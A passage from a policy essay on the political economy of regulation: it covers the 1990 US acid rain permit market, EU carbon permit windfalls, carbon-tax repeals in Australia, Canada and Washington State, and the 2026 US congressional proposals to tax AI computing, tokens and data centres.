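Then, within about a year, George H. W. Bush won the 1988 election after promising to be an environmental president, and George Mitchell of Maine, a state that suffered from acid rain, replaced Byrd as majority leader. Employment in eastern coal mines had also been falling, from about 202,000 in 1980 to 115,000 in 1990. Bush's staff took up a trading plan from the Environmental Defense Fund. According to *Lessons From the American Experiment With Market-Based Environmental Policies* (Stavins, 2001), the miners' union still opposed the plan because it expected utilities to switch to low-sulphur coal from non-union mines in the West. Byrd's proposal for generous aid to miners who lost their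 jobs failed by a single vote. The final bill passed the Senate 89 to 11 and the House 401 to 21.

Chan, Stavins and colleagues (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990*, call the free allocation of permits critical to winning the support, or at least the acquiescence, of the Midwestern power companies and their representatives. Congress and the administration thought it politically impossible to make companies pay both for the cleanup and for the pollution they were still allowed.

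### Who got the permits

For the main phase, which began in 2000, the basic rule gave each unit permits based on the fuel it had burned in 1985–87, multiplied by its 1985 emission rate or by 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units (a measure of heat), whichever was lower. Congress then added about 30 special provisions, which filled eight pages. One applied to states with more than 30 million kilowatts of generating capacity whose population had grown by over 25 per cent since 1980, and only Florida qualified. Another covered certain small units at utilities with fewer than 78,000 customers, and only two units in Springfield, Missouri, qualified. North Dakota, the home state of the Senate environment committee's chairman, got a clause for plants that burned local lignite.

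The cap held through all this because an overall "ratchet" scaled down nearly every allocation to fit it. Most of the negotiators expected the ratchet to cut allocations by less than 5 per cent, but when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculated the cut in 1992, it came to 9.6 per cent.

The states that both mined and burned high-sulphur coal did rather badly, although the evidence so far seemed to fit Stigler's theory. Joskow and Schmalensee found that these states received fewer permits than several plausible formulas would have given them. (Schmalensee had helped to prepare the Bush proposal, so he knew the negotiations well but was hardly a neutral judge of them.) Some coal states may have preferred a different benefit, the 3.5 million permits that Congress set aside for utilities that installed scrubbers and so could go on burning high-sulphur coal. That doesn't explain Georgia,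 which did badly on every count. It had some of the highest emissions in the country but no coal mines and little presence on the key committees.

Newcomers had to buy their permits, and independent power producers worried that the established utilities would refuse to sell. The law therefore made EPA hold back 2.8 per cent of permits for a yearly auction and return the proceeds to the utilities, though the utilities turned out not to hoard permits.

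### What the programme cut and what it cost

SO2 emissions from power plants fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, although coal-fired generation rose by 25 per cent over roughly the same period. In *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) report nearly complete compliance, which they attribute to continuous monitors on the smokestacks and a fine of $2,000 for each excess ton. They put the annual cost at $0.5 billion to $2 billion. Before the law passed, the utilities' trade association had forecast $7.5 billion and EPA $6.1 billion.

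Estimates of the savings compared with more prescriptive rules range from 15 to 90 per cent, but trading wasn't the only cause. Railway deregulation, which had made it much cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana, accounts for about a third of the early emissions reductions. Cheaper coal would also have lowered the cost of an ordinary emissions standard, though not of a rule that required scrubbers everywhere.

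The benefits came to between $59 billion and $116 billion a year, and more than 95 per cent of them came from better human health rather than healthier lakes or forests. Sulphur dioxide forms fine particles that damage people's health, but the evidence for this became strong only after 1990. Such large benefits were a good reason to tighten the cap, but the law gave EPA no power to do so.

### How the market collapsed

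President George W. Bush asked Congress for a lower cap in 2002, but the bill died in committee. In 2005 EPA tried to get the same result by regulation with the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which covered 28 eastern states and the District of Columbia. *Clean Air After the CAIR Decision* (McCarthy, Parker and Meltz, 2008) says the rule was widely regarded as the administration's most significant environmental measure. Many plants would have had to hand in extra permits for every ton they emitted. Utilities could save existing permits for use under the new rule, so the permit price rose above $1,200.

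North Carolina, other states and several utilities sued. The Clean Air Act requires each state to prevent pollution that spoils a neighbouring state's air, and under unlimited trading an upwind plant could buy permits and keep polluting. On 11 July 2008 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule. ELR's *North Carolina v. EPA* reports that the court also held that EPA had unlawfully interfered with the acid rain programme by tying the new cuts to that programme's permits. The permit price fell from $315 to $115 that day. The court later let the rule stand until EPA could replace it, but the replacement, issued in 2011, limited most trading to within each state, and utilities had little use left for the federal permits.

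The table shows the price of a one-ton permit at EPA's auctions. The sources are EPA's *2006 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2006), *2025 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2025) and *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2026) for those three years, and Schmalensee and Stavins for the others.

| Year | Price |
|---|---|
| 2004 | $273 |
| 2005 | $703 |
| 2006 | $860 |
| 2008 | $390 |
| 2009 | $70 |
| 2012 | $0.56 |
| 2025 | $0.01 |
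| 2026 | No bids |

In 2025 a single bidder bought all 250,000 permits on offer for $2,500. The 1990 law still requires EPA to hold the auctions. The cap of 8.95 million tons is also still law, but coal plants emitted only 705,000 tons in 2025, about 8 per cent of the cap. *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* (Reilly, 2026) reports that this was 18 per cent more than the year before, an increase the cap did nothing to prevent.

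### Free permits and windfall profits in Europe

The European Union started its carbon market in 2005. Member states had to give away at least 95 per cent of the permits in the first three years and at least 90 per cent in the next five.

American legislators had assumed that customers would get the value of free permits, because in 1990 state regulators set electricity prices according to what utilities had spent. Most European power companies sold into competitive markets, where even free permits raise the price of electricity. A coal plant emits roughly 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If a permit sells for €20, generating that megawatt-hour uses up €18 worth of permits that the company could have sold, so it won't generate unless the price of electricity also covers the €18. Consumers pay more, the company keeps the money, and a nuclear plant that needs no permits gets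 the higher price too.

Economists have measured how much of the permit price power companies passed on to electricity buyers. *CO2 Cost Pass-Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) estimated pass-through of between 60 and 100 per cent in Germany and the Netherlands. *Pass-Through of Emissions Costs in Electricity Markets* (Fabra and Reguant, 2014) used detailed data on Spanish power companies' bids and found that they passed on almost all of the permit price.

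In April 2006, the permit price halved in a few days after it emerged that governments had issued more permits than companies needed. If investors had seen permits mainly as a burden, shares in carbon-intensive companies should have risen. *Profiting from Regulation* (Bushnell, Chyong and Mansur, 2013) found that they fell, especially for companies that sold mostly within the EU. This is a better share-price test than the one on cotton dust, because the shock was large and sudden. It supports Buchanan and Tullock's claim that a limit can make the firms it restricts richer, provided they can raise their prices.

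A government can win emitters' consent by giving away far fewer permits than Europe did. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that giving American emitters about 15 per cent of the permits in perpetuity would have fully compensated them, on average, for a carbon market. European governments gave away more than 90 per cent, and the windfalls became an embarrassment. From 2013 most power companies had to buy all their permits. Steel, cement and other industries with foreign competitors kept many of their free permits, arguing that they couldn't raise prices without losing customers. In 2023 the EU agreed to phase out free permits for several of these industries by 2034 while charging importers for the carbon in their goods.

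So a government can take back a free allocation. This was easier for the EU because it had allocated permits for a few years at a time, so companies never had a permanent entitlement, and because finance ministries stood to gain from auctions.

### An energy tax and a carbon cap in Congress

In 1993 President Clinton proposed a tax on the heat content of fuels to help reduce the deficit. Manufacturers, oil companies and farm groups campaigned against it, and many won exemptions. The House passed it as part of the budget by 219 votes to 213. In the Senate, Democrats had a majority of two on the Finance Committee, so the tax failed when David Boren of oil-producing Oklahoma refused to support it. Congress settled for raising the tax on motor fuel by 4.3 cents per gallon.

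The sponsors of the next big attempt, the Waxman-Markey bill of 2009, had learned from this. They proposed capping carbon dioxide and giving away 85 per cent of the permits at first. Electricity companies would have got about 35 per cent of the permits, mostly through local distributors that had to use them for their customers' benefit. Factories with foreign competitors would have got up to 15 per cent. Much of the design came from the US Climate Action Partnership, in which companies such as General Electric, Duke Energy and DuPont had negotiated with environmental groups for two years. The bill passed the House by 219 to 212, but the Senate gave up on its own version in July 2010.

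Despite the free permits, the House vote on Waxman-Markey was almost the same as the 1993 vote on the tax, and the bill met the same fate. The comparison is rough, because the 1993 vote was on a whole budget. The permits won over companies that would have fought a tax, but opponents still called the bill "cap-and-tax". Schmalensee and Stavins suspect that President Obama helped opponents by proposing, in an early budget, to auction every permit, but they put more weight on polarisation. In 1990, 87 per cent of House Republicans had voted for the clean air bill, and in 2009 only 4 per cent voted for Waxman-Markey. In *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) blamed the strategy, because the bill's backers had struck a bargain among insiders and had no organised public behind them when the opposition mobilised voters.

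The failure also counts against Keohane and colleagues' expectation that market instruments would suit new problems best. Stavins had named climate change as a case for optimism for that reason. When no rule exists yet, there is one less group of opponents, but a carbon cap would have affected nearly every industry and household. The acid rain programme covered one industry and barely affected electricity prices. AI is also a new problem, but that alone is no reason to expect a tax or a cap to pass easily.

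### Why some reforms last

*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik 2008) follows several American reforms after Congress enacted them. Patashnik argues that a reform lasts when people make investments that depend on it, when it creates beneficiaries who will defend it, and when it changes institutions in ways that are hard to reverse. Airline deregulation met all three conditions. Airlines rebuilt their networks around hubs, low-cost carriers emerged that could not have existed before, and Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which left no agency to restore the old system. The tax reform of 1986, which traded lower rates for fewer loopholes, eroded because the congressional tax committees kept their full power to grant new loopholes and no organised group had a strong interest in stopping them.

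The acid rain market does not fit this theory well. Utilities had bought equipment and saved up permits, and brokers made a living from trading. Chan and colleagues write that nearly everyone involved was sorry to see the market end. It still ended, because an older part of the Clean Air Act conflicted with it and Congress did not pass a law to resolve the conflict. The physical investments did last, because utilities do not remove scrubbers when permit prices fall.

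Europe's carbon market recovered from a similar slump. By 2013 a glut of permits had pushed the price below €5. EU legislators then created a reserve that withdraws surplus permits. It started in 2019, and within a few years the price had passed €90. The legislators had the power to adjust the system, and member governments had a reason to want it adjusted because they received the auction revenue.

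Australia's carbon price lasted two years. It began in July 2012 at A$23 a tonne, although Prime Minister Julia Gillard had promised before an election that there would be no carbon tax. Tony Abbott made repeal the centre of his 2013 campaign, won, and abolished the carbon price in July 2014. Households had received tax cuts and higher benefits to offset the cost, and Abbott let them keep most of these, so they had little to lose from repeal. Companies had had little time to invest in response to the price. Australia has since brought back a limit on emissions, but only for its largest industrial sites.

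Canada is the most useful comparison because it ran two carbon-pricing schemes side by side from 2019. Consumers in most provinces paid a charge on fuel that had reached C$80 a tonne by 2024, or about 18 cents on a litre of petrol. The government returned most of the money to households, and by the Parliamentary Budget Officer's estimates most of them got back more than they paid in the charge. But the rebate was less visible than the price of petrol, and many people didn't notice it. The Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre campaigned to "axe the tax", and in March 2025 the new Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, set the charge to zero on his first day in office. He kept the separate price on industrial emissions, under which a factory pays only for emissions above a benchmark for its industry. The benchmark amounts to a large free allocation, and the scheme adds little to the prices voters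 see. Its survival is partly nominal, because in 2025 companies in Alberta could buy credits for well under half of the official price of C$95.

Voters in Washington State kept a carbon rule despite its visible cost, although the previous two cases suggest that such a cost will sink a rule. They had rejected carbon taxes in 2016 and 2018, but the legislature passed a cap-and-trade law in 2021. Auctions began in 2023, and critics blamed them for expensive petrol. In November 2024 about 62 per cent of voters rejected a measure to repeal the law. Unlike Canada, Washington had spent the revenue on specific programmes such as public transport, so the campaign against repeal could list what would be cut. The market was still running in June 2026, when the auction price came close to the level at which the state releases extra permits, according to Carbon Pulse's *Q2 Washington auction clears at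 less than $1 below APCR trigger* (2026).

One referendum in a strongly Democratic state is weak evidence, but it fits both Patashnik's account and Olson's. A transport agency will campaign to keep its funding, while a household won't campaign to keep a small rebate.

### What might carry over to AI

Free allocation is probably the most reliable way to get frontier developers to accept a limit. In AI, it could mean computing permits based on past use, credits against a levy, or automatic approval for existing models. The public pays for the concession through higher prices or lost revenue, and legislators desperate for a deal are likely to give away too much. Europe's experience suggests granting any such benefit for a few years at a time, so that a later government can withdraw it without breaking a promise.

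A rule is more likely to be repealed if customers see its cost as a separate item on their bills. The price of using a model of a given quality has been falling fast, so a modest charge on developers might only slow the fall, which few customers would notice. A separate tax on each subscription would be much easier to campaign against. If a rule raises revenue, it may be safer when the money supports organisations that would miss it, though economists often prefer to return it to everyone equally.

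The acid rain cap also shows the risk of writing fixed numbers into statutes. An AI law that covers models trained with more than a set amount of computing could remain in force for decades but stop constraining developers within a few years, as they find ways to get the same abilities from less computing. Developers would then have no reason to seek its repeal. Letting an agency revise the number would address this, but developers would then lobby the agency.

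### Why the analogy may be weak

Permit trading depends on measuring harm in units, which is much harder for AI than for smoke. Chan and colleagues mention an industry participant who first opposed the smokestack monitors because of their cost and later saw them as central to the acid rain programme's legitimacy. Regulators could monitor chip use just as closely and still not know whether a training run had produced a harmless translation system or a model that helps someone design a pathogen.

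Trading also assumes that it doesn't matter who holds the permits. Stavins points out that permits work best when a pollutant mixes widely, so that a ton from one plant does as much harm as a ton from another. Carbon dioxide meets this condition very well. Sulphur dioxide met it only partly, and the court case that wrecked the market was about that problem. For AI, the assumption is plainly false if a careless developer can buy permits from a careful one. A regulator could restrict who may buy, but that would be closer to licensing than to a market.

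Power plants run for decades and utilities grow slowly, so 1985–87 was a reasonable baseline for permits that took effect years later. A frontier developer's use of computing can multiply in a year or two, so any baseline would be out of date before the law came into force. The investments that hold a reform in place may also be easier to reverse, since a developer can quickly disband a testing team.

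The legal scholar Boyd (2021), in *The Poverty of Theory*, makes a broader objection that applies to any comparison of this kind. He argues that treating policies as tools to pick from a menu has distracted people from whether governments have the staff, knowledge and institutions to solve the problem. He also argues that emissions trading has achieved much less for the climate than its supporters expected. His concern about government capacity is reasonable for AI, where most of the expertise is inside the companies. But it doesn't refute the political findings, because the questions of who pays, who notices and who would lose from repeal apply to any rule, including one that an expert, well-staffed agency enforces.

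## Taxes on computing power and AI tokens

By Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning, existing firms should dislike a tax more than almost any other rule, because they pay on every unit and someone else keeps the money. Members of the US Congress proposed several taxes on AI in 2026, so this prediction can now be tested. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, suggested a token tax more than a year before Congress had a bill for one, which fits the prediction poorly. He raised the idea in the interview behind Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), where he also warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

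### Raising money and pricing risk

A government might tax AI to raise money or to discourage something harmful, and a tax that does one well usually does the other badly. A tax meant to raise money should fall on something companies will keep doing anyway. A tax meant to discourage harm should equal the harm each extra unit of the taxed activity does to outsiders, and the more it changes behaviour, the less it raises. Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that lawmakers started arguing about which tax to adopt before settling what it was for.

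Suppose a training run has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the government taxes the developer the expected harm, $100 million. If $30 million of safety work would halve the chance, and so cut the tax to $50 million, the developer will do the work. A tax on chip-hours creates no such incentive, because the chips run just as long either way. A government could refund part of the tax to developers that pass a safety test, but it would then need a good test, which is the difficult part of most other AI rules too.

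*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) includes systemic risks from rapid frontier development among the harms that a tax might address. The lawmakers' proposals mostly aim to provide money for workers and communities. The closest to a textbook corrective tax is the Clean Cloud Act, a Senate bill on carbon emissions. Its fee starts at $20 for each ton that a data centre's power supply emits above a baseline and rises every year by $10 plus inflation, according to a Senate EPW Committee summary.

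### What a tax could be charged on

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options ranging from water fees to a tax on robotaxis. Five possible tax bases matter most for frontier developers.

| Charged on | Who pays first | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Buyers or importers | Chips already installed |
| Data-centre energy | Data-centre operators | Extra computing from more efficient chips |
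| Training computation | Developers | Risks from how people use a finished model |
| Tokens | Sellers of access to models | Models that companies run for themselves |
| Revenue | Sellers of access to models | AI given away or bundled with other products |

A tax on training computation would come closest to targeting frontier developers alone, since only a few companies do the largest training runs. The main congressional proposals would tax other things, which suits their purpose because most of the money in AI comes from the use of models.

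A token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word. Tokens seem like a natural unit to tax because developers already bill by them, but each developer decides how to divide text into tokens. An interviewee in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* said that "if you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble".

Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood make a different objection in an article for Brookings. They want governments to distinguish final services from productive investment. If a drug company pays tax on the tokens it uses to design a medicine, the tax raises the cost of making the medicine, much like a tax on laboratory equipment. A tax on a consumer's chatbot subscription doesn't have this effect. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, which Brookings disclosed.)

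### The proposals in Congress

| Sponsor | Charged on, and rate | Use of the money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen. Elizabeth Warren | Data-centre energy, with the largest operators paying most | Health care, education, guaranteed jobs | Magazine article, May 2026 |
| Rep. Greg Casar | 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue, rising with unemployment | Public jobs programme | Introduced 6 August 2026 |
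| Sen. Ron Wyden | Data centres' receipts, at a "low single-digit" rate | Undecided, with priority for people whom AI harms economically | Draft text released 23 October 2026 |
| Sen. Mark Kelly | AI use, digital advertising and AI firms' excess profits | Training, unemployment benefits, small businesses | Introduced 24 September 2026 |

Warren's plan is the least developed. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes it as part of a package with a wealth tax and a corporate minimum tax, and Particle.news' *Warren Proposes Energy Tax on Data Centers to Fund Worker Protections* adds that the largest operators would pay most. A House bill from Andrea Salinas gives a better idea of what an energy tax might cost. According to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, the bill would charge data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity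 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, and Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. If an AI chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, and rents for $3 an hour, the tax would add 1.5 cents an hour, or 0.5% of the rental price.

Casar's bill has the most carefully designed trigger. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that the rates are 2% of token value and 3% of revenue while unemployment is 5% or less, and that they increase as unemployment rises further. A developer would owe whichever sum is larger. In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Casar said this stops companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token. Most developers would probably pay the 3%, because the token tax is larger only when the tokens' value is more than one and a half times the revenue. That might happen if a developer sold tokens cheaply inside a bundle.

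Rep. Greg Casar says in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that the tax would also save some jobs by making automation less attractive. At these rates the effect would be small. If a company replaces an employee who costs $60,000 with a model that costs $1,000, a 3% tax adds $30.

When Google runs its models on its own chips, it doesn't bill itself, so there are no receipts for Wyden's tax to apply to. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would therefore set a minimum for taxable receipts, based on costs. For example, if a data centre cost $10 billion and the rules counted a fifth of that each year, plus $500 million in running costs and a 20% profit markup, its deemed receipts would be $3 billion and a 3% tax would come to $90 million. The minimum would apply to the biggest operators, for example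 those with more than $25 billion in data-centre assets, and to data centres that mainly serve a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. A developer that rents all its computing power could therefore still make its landlord subject to the minimum.

The staff also proposed a form of grandfathering in which operators would pay less on assets from before 2024, but the largest companies wouldn't get this discount. That is unusual, since grandfathering in pollution policy often benefited the largest incumbents. The plan's other half would end several tax breaks, but only for new data centres, so companies that have already built would keep an advantage over those that build later.

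Kelly's bill uses the strangest unit. The tax columnist Leahey (2026) pointed out that it puts a price on "computational processing" but defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of data. Ten kilobytes of plain English is about 1,700 words, while a one-minute video can take up 60 megabytes, or 6,000 units. If the tax counts the data that a model generates, as Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes it, a developer would owe thousands of times more for a one-minute video than for a legal opinion that took far more computing. Output size is a poor guide to computing, revenue, lost jobs or danger.

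Kelly's fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, which it would repay out of the taxes. Among other things, it would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of wages for 26 weeks. The Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers support the bill, according to Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), but the bill had no co-sponsors when he introduced it.

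### Who would bear a 3% tax

According to Yang's *Tax the Bots*, Amodei suggested a token tax of 3% of revenue. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would owe $1.5 billion, enough to pay 25,000 workers $60,000 each in a country with more than 160 million workers. A token tax therefore can't replace many lost wages unless AI revenue grows far larger or the rate rises.

The burden on the developer depends on its profit margin. The tax takes a tenth of its profit if it keeps 30 cents of every dollar of revenue, and half if it keeps 6 cents. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable, so they pay no federal corporate income tax. They would still owe a tax on revenue.

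Developers could add the tax to their prices if all their competitors owed it too. Google did this in Britain, where it began charging advertisers a 2% fee in 2020 after the government imposed a 2% tax on digital services. If the price of AI of a given quality halves every year, a 3% increase would cancel out about two weeks of that decline.

A developer would find it harder to pass the tax on to customers if they could switch to an untaxed rival. With $50 billion in revenue and a 10% margin, a developer that absorbed the whole tax would see its profit fall from $5 billion to $3.5 billion. Open-weight models are an obvious way for customers to avoid the tax, since a company can run one on its own servers without buying tokens. Casar's bill is meant to close this gap by taxing a company that deploys an open-weight model, but only if the company uses it to cut workforce costs. A bank that used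 a model to replace 200 clerks would presumably owe the tax, but one that used it to avoid hiring 200 clerks could reasonably argue that it had cut nothing. Tax inspectors would have to settle such disputes at thousands of companies.

Wyden's tax would cover open-weight models more easily, because they need data centres too. OpenAI and Anthropic would pay much of it through higher rents, and so would a start-up that hosts somebody else's open-weight model. The tax does leave a geographical gap, since it applies to data centres in the United States and the staff left the treatment of foreign ones for later.

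### Tax breaks for data centres

So far, tax policy has mostly benefited the industry through exemptions. A sales-tax exemption for servers has the opposite effect of a compute levy because it lowers the cost of computing power. Where the sales tax is 6%, the exemption saves an operator $60 million on every $1 billion of equipment, and it can do so again each time the equipment is replaced.

Virginia's tax exemption for data centres is one of the most valuable. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* puts its value at nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025. Salinas hopes to raise about as much from the entire country. In 2026 a dispute over the exemption delayed the state budget. The Senate's finance committee proposed a fee of $35 to $45 per kilowatt on data centres' diesel generators, which would have raised $1.2 billion in fiscal 2028, while the House of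 Delegates wanted to keep the exemption. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026) describes a compromise that kept the exemption, which subsidises investment, and added a surtax on the electricity data centres use to operate.

We would expect exemptions like this one under Wilson's "client politics", because a few companies gain a lot and each taxpayer loses a little. Competition between states makes them harder to remove. If a data centre would bring a state $100 million a year in other taxes, the state gains by waiving $60 million to win it from a neighbour. The neighbour can reason the same way, and the company may end up with most of the $100 million even though it was going to build somewhere anyway. This doesn't prove capture, since Virginia did get the data centres and may have wanted them.

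The federal breaks are less specific to AI. Under bonus depreciation, a company deducts the full cost of equipment in the first year instead of spreading it over several. At a tax rate of 21%, a company that buys $10 billion of chips gets all $2.1 billion of its tax savings in the first year. Getting the savings early amounts to an interest-free loan from the government. Only companies with taxable profits benefit directly, so the break helps Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta more than OpenAI or Anthropic. Ramzanali reports that those four and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks of all kinds in 2025.

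Wyden would deny bonus depreciation to new data centres, and so would a July bill from Senator Mark Warner. The Real Estate Roundtable, a property industry group, called Wyden's changes "discriminatory tax penalties" in Roundtable Weekly because other industries would keep the same deductions. That objection is reasonable for bonus depreciation, but not for state exemptions written specially for data centres. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, which generally opposes taxes, wants to end those subsidies and predicts that companies will build the data centres without them. Microsoft seems to hold a similar view of some of them, since it promised in January 2026 to stop asking for local property tax breaks.

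### Who would receive tradable compute permits

A government that wanted to limit computing could issue permits instead of setting a tax. Most of the politics would then be about who got the permits.

Suppose the government caps training at 100 units a year, and five developers used 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 units last year. A permit for each unit is worth $200 million. If the government hands out permits according to past use, the leader gets permits worth $8 billion for free. If it auctions them, the treasury collects $20 billion, including $8 billion from the leader for the same permits, so the leader would much prefer the handout.

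The smallest developer has a bigger problem. If it now needs 15 units, it must buy 10 more permits for $2 billion, and the only sellers are rivals that would rather it didn't have them. A reserve for newcomers, like the one in the acid rain programme, would matter more in AI than it did for utilities, which had local monopolies and weren't competing with one another.

It is also unclear who counts as the user of the computing. Under the acid rain law, permits went to the owners of power plants. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own many of the data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent. If permits went to the owners of the chips, these two developers would need their landlords' permission to train, and those landlords sell competing models. The developers would presumably lobby for permits to go to whoever trains the model, and the landlords for permits to go to whoever owns the chips.

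### The five questions applied to AI taxes

Developers, or the data center owners they rent from, would pay tax on every unit of computing power or every token, however careful the developers were, and the proposals would spend the revenue on other people. That alone should make developers resist. The taxes also wouldn't keep newcomers out. Casar's bill is aimed at large companies, and Wyden's staff would exempt small local operators that don't serve the biggest cloud companies, so the leading developers would pay while some smaller competitors didn't. The leaders could pass the cost on to customers only where the tax also covered foreign and open-weight models, which is the hardest part of the tax to write.

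Developers would have plenty of details to lobby over. A "low single-digit" tax could mean 1% or 4%, a difference of $3 billion a year on annual receipts of $100 billion. They could also lobby over the definition of a token and the size of the deemed profit markup, which few voters will follow.

These taxes look mild, though, when judged by whether they could stop a product or impose an unlimited cost. No release would have to wait for approval, and a company can include a tax of 3% of revenue in its forecasts. We should expect developers to oppose the taxes steadily and put a lot of effort into the definitions, but not to fight as desperately as they might over a refused licence. A developer that feared licensing might even offer to pay a tax instead.

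### Developers that endorse taxes

Yandle doubted that anyone could name a firm that had lobbied for a tax on itself. Amodei's suggestion of a tax on token revenue comes close to a counterexample. Such a tax would fall more heavily on Anthropic, which depends on selling access to its models, than on Google or Meta, which depend on advertising, so his suggestion is hard to explain as an attempt to raise rivals' costs.

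In June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income*, he wrote that a universal basic income might be necessary if AI displaced many workers and permanently reduced the demand for labour, and that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could fund it. In January he had also given a more strategic reason to support a tax. Roll Call quotes him warning billionaires that if they don't support a good one, they'll get "a bad version designed by a mob".

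In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed what many frontier developers would consider a bad version of an AI tax. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* describes a one-time tax of 50%, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in sales. A company worth $500 billion would owe $250 billion, as much as it would pay in about 167 years under a token tax of 3% of revenue that came to $1.5 billion a year. Amodei suggested the token tax a year before Sanders published his bill, so he can't have been responding to it, although he may have expected something like it.

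*Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a policy paper OpenAI published in April 2026, suggests raising taxes on capital gains at the top, on corporate income or on "sustained AI-driven returns", and exploring "taxes related to automated labor" (Fortune, 2026). It also proposes a public wealth fund that would pay citizens a share of the gains from AI, with some of the initial money coming from AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the paper a starting point and not a prescription (The Next Web, 2026).

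Most of these proposals would cost OpenAI very little at present. It has no profits, so a higher corporate tax would not affect it yet, and its shareholders would pay the tax on capital gains. A tax on automated labour or a contribution to the fund could cost it a significant amount, but OpenAI proposed no rate for the tax and described the fund as something to build with government. The case for acting soon also depends on how many jobs disappear, and in late May Altman said that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely.

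Osmonbekov asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported the proposed taxes or public ownership, and neither responded. Endorsing the principle of a tax is cheap. A developer that put its lobbyists behind a bill with a rate and a starting date would be a much better counterexample to Yandle. (Osmonbekov did find a smaller company willing to name a figure. The founder of DuckDuckGo, a search company that uses AI, said it would pay a 10% token tax.)

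The past conduct of Google, Meta and Nvidia is more informative than their statements of principle. Trade groups that represent Google and Meta sued Maryland in 2021 over its tax on digital advertising, and they would probably also sue over the advertising tax in Kelly's bill. In August 2025, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for the export licences it needed to sell them there. This suggests that a company will accept a tax far above 3% when the alternative is a ban.

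The prediction of strong resistance therefore needs only a small correction. Developers will support taxes that are conditional, distant or better for them than a likely alternative, and Amodei may well sincerely support others too. The industry can afford to fight the rest, since Yang puts the AI lobby's funds at $185 million. A developer facing a tax bill of $1.5 billion a year could spend that much by itself and expect to recover it within a year if it lowered the chance of the tax by 12.5 percentage points.

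### Would an AI tax last?

Taxes on AI are popular in the polls that Ramzanali cites. In one, 64% of voters in closely contested states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In another, 69% of working-class voters wanted to tax large corporations that replace workers with AI. Advocacy groups published both polls, and neither question mentioned higher bills for voters. The 1972 water pollution law also had broad support while its costs were vague.

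These taxes are popular, but none has yet become law. Mollenkamp, in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. The Democrats' milder taxes are also unlikely to pass. Some Republicans are open to the idea, and Senator Josh Hawley called the push for a tax "not bad". But Senator Mike Rounds, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, expects a tax to slow American AI development and send it abroad. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

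Opponents will keep making Rounds's argument after a tax passes. Leddy quotes Tax Foundation analysts who warn that limiting depreciation only for American data centres may drive investment overseas. The danger is real for training, which a company can do far from its customers. But it is easy to exaggerate when tax rates are low, because a developer that moves abroad to save 2% or 3% must still find chips, electricity and a government it trusts. Wyden's staff have already covered data centres in space, so they are thinking about avoidance, but data centres abroad are a more pressing problem.

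Other countries face a different obstacle in American trade pressure. Canada adopted a 3% tax on large companies' digital revenue and abandoned it in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. A foreign token tax that fell mainly on American developers could be abandoned for the same reason.

A token tax can also lose its base, because some newer models do part of their reasoning in internal states that never become tokens. A fixed charge, by contrast, takes a larger share of the price as prices fall. If a charge per 10 kilobytes starts at 3% of the price and the price drops by 90%, the charge becomes 30% of the price, and customers will start to notice it. A percentage of revenue avoids this, which is one reason to prefer Casar's design to Kelly's unit.

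Casar's bill would also give grants to states, cities, unions and non-profit organisations, all of which have experience defending their funding. That should make the tax harder to repeal than one whose proceeds go into small payments to everyone. But the rate stays low unless unemployment rises, so in good times the programme would have little money and few defenders. If Congress repealed the tax then, it would not be in place for the kind of recession Casar designed it for.

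## Licensing and government approval of models

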